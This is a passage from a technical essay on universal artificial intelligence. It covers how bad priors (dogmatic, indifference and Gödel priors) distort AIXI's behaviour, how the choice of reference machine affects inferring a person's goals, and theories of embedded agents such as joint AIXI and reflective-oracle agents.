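The choice of machine matters more for AIXI, which sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Let π be any policy that a program can compute, and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν turns into the "hell" of Hutter's earlier example, with a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

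ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every environment that ξ covers, so it counts as universal.

Suppose the total discounted reward always lies between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. After rescaling, ν has about 99 per cent of the weight and ξ about 1 per cent. While the agent follows π, both give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged. Disobeying π would earn 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so the expected reward from disobeying is below 0.01. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. As long as that holds, it never learns that hell does not exist, because it could find out only by disobeying.

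Such an agent can do very badly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because the punishment it expects for deviating from the policy would come after that reward. The Legg–Hutter measure is just as easy to manipulate, since on a suitable machine an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

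Under the *indifference prior*, the machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program. Each bit determines whether the environment swaps left and right at one of the first m steps. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so going left and going right have the same expected results. An agent that lives for m steps is then indifferent among all policies, and a complete record of its behaviour would reveal only how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

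Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent devised by Tor Lattimore. Its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine is used. For this to happen, it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Anyone inferring its goal would also have to distinguish its experiments from its mistakes.

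### When two explanations predict the same actions

More data or more exploration can correct a bad choice of machine in prediction and, to some extent, in action. But neither helps an observer choose between two explanations of a person that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could choose a language in which the intended pair has the one-bit program 0 and all other pairs have very long programs. Müller's construction is enough to reverse the result in the corridor. The intended pair's program shrinks from 26 bits to 1 and the indifferent pair's grows from 15 to 16, so the odds change from 2,048 to 1 against the intended pair to 32,768 to 1 in its favour. Another observer could reserve the program 0 for the negated pair and be almost certain that the person hates coffee.

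Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, but the choice between two sensible machines can also change which explanation is shorter. Switching machines can change the gap in length between two explanations by as much as the combined length of the translators in both directions. A translator between ordinary programming languages usually takes thousands of bits. The intended pair was behind by 11 bits in the corridor and ahead by 3 in the thousand-room building, so a change of language could easily reverse either result.

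### The search for a natural machine

In Müller's example, the second machine needs one bit to imitate the first, but the first needs all million bits of s to imitate the second. He therefore hoped to weight each machine by how easily other machines imitate it. A universal machine that has read one random bit acts as a new machine, because it will still process whatever program follows. Each further random bit leads to another machine, which produces a random walk. If this walk spent a stable share of its time at each universal machine, the shares would provide natural weights, and contrived machines would get very little weight.

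Müller proved that no stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The walk can follow an endless chain of machines and never return, because each machine in the chain leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches one. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set.

That choice is also arbitrary, because any computable way of renaming the outputs turns one suitable set of machines into another equally suitable set. In the corridor, one observer might record each move as left or right, while another records whether it agrees with RRLR. The second observer would describe the person's policy as "always agree" and the policy RRRR as "agree except in room 3". Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This seems right for attempts that use only mathematics. An observer could still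 prefer the language whose basic terms people find natural, but that would be an assumption about people, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann recommend.

Hutter has suggested accepting only machines that have short translators to and from the reference machine. As Leike and Hutter note, this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The restriction would also admit some dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, which takes very few bits if π is a policy such as "stay put".

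Armstrong and Mindermann's c-reasonable condition does not determine a single machine either. The machine that reserves the program 0 for the intended pair fails the condition for any c below 28, because the intended pair takes 1 bit on it and the negated pair takes 29. A small c therefore rules out this kind of rigging, but it also prevents the language from strongly favouring the right goal over its opposite.

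Because Kosoy's g changes by at most a constant between machines, an agent whose g is infinite on one machine has an infinite g on all of them, but no computer program has an infinite g. The constant could easily be larger than the g of the person in the corridor, which is a few bits at most. For a much more capable agent, the constant would be too small to cast doubt on whether the agent has a goal, but it could still affect which of two goals with similar values of g we attribute to the agent.

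### Why AIXI stands outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing in the environment can change the rule AIXI uses to choose its actions. None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself, because each hypothesis is a program and no program can compute AIXI's policy.

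Limiting the computation does not remove the difficulty. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so its hypotheses exclude every world that contains it, and it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

In another of Soares's examples, an agent can take one prize from a box or get all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward depends on both what the agent does and how much it computes, so none of the environments AIXI considers can represent the game. An observer who saw the agent take one prize might conclude that it did not care about the other nine, when it was only avoiding overheating.

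### Finding the person in a physical description

Suppose an observer has a complete physical description of the corridor, particle by particle, with no labels. Before asking what the person wants, the observer has to decide which particles make up the person.

The person might use a motorised wheelchair with a fault that makes it reverse in room 3 whenever they push the stick to the right. If the chair is part of the agent, the agent's policy is RRLR. If it is part of the environment, the person pushes right in each of the first four rooms, so their policy is RRRR and contains no mistake. The particles move the same way in both cases. A simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs cannot help until someone has decided where the agent ends, because that decision determines which policy the pairs must explain.

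The observer also needs to know what the agent could have done instead. Ng and Russell's condition, for example, compares the agent's action in each state with every other available action. This is easy in AIXI's framework, where one can run an environment program on any sequence of actions. But in a deterministic physical world, the person's next move follows from the positions of the particles, and Soares asks what it means to suppose that the part labelled "agent" did something else. The test that Kosoy's PreDCA uses to find running programs is one attempt at an answer.

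Goals also have to refer to something in the description. Soares considers an agent whose task is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Scoring a model of the world by this goal requires finding the atoms in it, and a model based on quantum mechanics may contain nothing that corresponds to them exactly. The utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter added to AIXI score only actions and observations, so they don't require this search, but they also can't distinguish real coffee from an imitation that looks and tastes identical.

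The prior also depends on the vocabulary used to describe goals. "Get to the coffee" is a short description on a machine that already has names for rooms and drinks. Described in terms of particles, the same goal could take thousands of bits, while keeping a certain cluster of atoms moving back and forth might take far fewer. An observer who started from physics might therefore favour pacing as the person's goal, for reasons unrelated to the person.

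### What theories of embedded agents offer an observer

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary between agent and world. In their model the environment computes the agent and can rewrite it. A designer chooses only the agent's initial program, π₁, up to some maximum length, so as to maximise V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π₁ … π_{t−1}) [γ_t u(π₁ … π_t) + V(π₁ … π_t)].

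Here π_t is what the agent has become by step t, ρ is a forecast of how the world will change it, u is a utility function, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The formula needs no separate actions or observations. In the Game of Life, the cellular automaton that Oesterheld also mentions, the agent could start as a square of cells, and u could be 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. A well-designed agent might have to detect and avoid moving patterns that would destroy the heart.

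The agent need not represent u, so someone who looked inside it might not find the goal the designer chose it for. It can also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring don't specify what would then make it the same agent, so they don't tell an observer where to look. Soares objects that their formula needs a forecast ρ, which already assumes the beliefs about the world that a theory of induction ought to supply. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

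Their own *joint AIXI* is a smaller change. It applies Solomonoff's prior to a single string of alternating actions and observations, so the same programs have to account for both. An observer who models a person and their surroundings together does something similar. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a trivial world. Suppose a lamp lights up after every step to the right and stays dark after every step to the left. For some sequences of moves, the predicted probability that the lamp will match the move never stays high, and the probability assigned to the lamp's record falls to zero. The pattern is easy to learn with AIXI's usual prior, because one of its short programs just copies the action.

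The proof uses moves that no program could generate and that an adversary in effect chooses. Joint AIXI might never make such moves, and people seem unlikely to make them either. If the predictor rescales its probabilities so they always add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment whatever the moves are. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

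They are more enthusiastic about a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Given the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they can include it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent, and the true universe is always among the hypotheses, so several such agents can predict one another consistently. A simplicity prior favours universes whose agents resemble each other, because describing one agent provides part of the description of the next. An agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

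This gives an observer who resembles the person a formal reason to ask what they themselves would do in the corridor. It also changes what an observer can infer from some actions. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An observer who assumes each player treats the other's choice as fixed would take cooperation as a sign of concern for the other player or as a mistake. But two identical agents of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe would cooperate even if each cared only about its own payoff, because each expects the other to choose as it does.

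Their theory still starts from fixed sets of actions and observations, and they leave out the possibility that the environment modifies the agent's policy. To apply it to the person in the wheelchair, an observer would already have to know whether the agent's action is the push on the stick or the movement of the chair.
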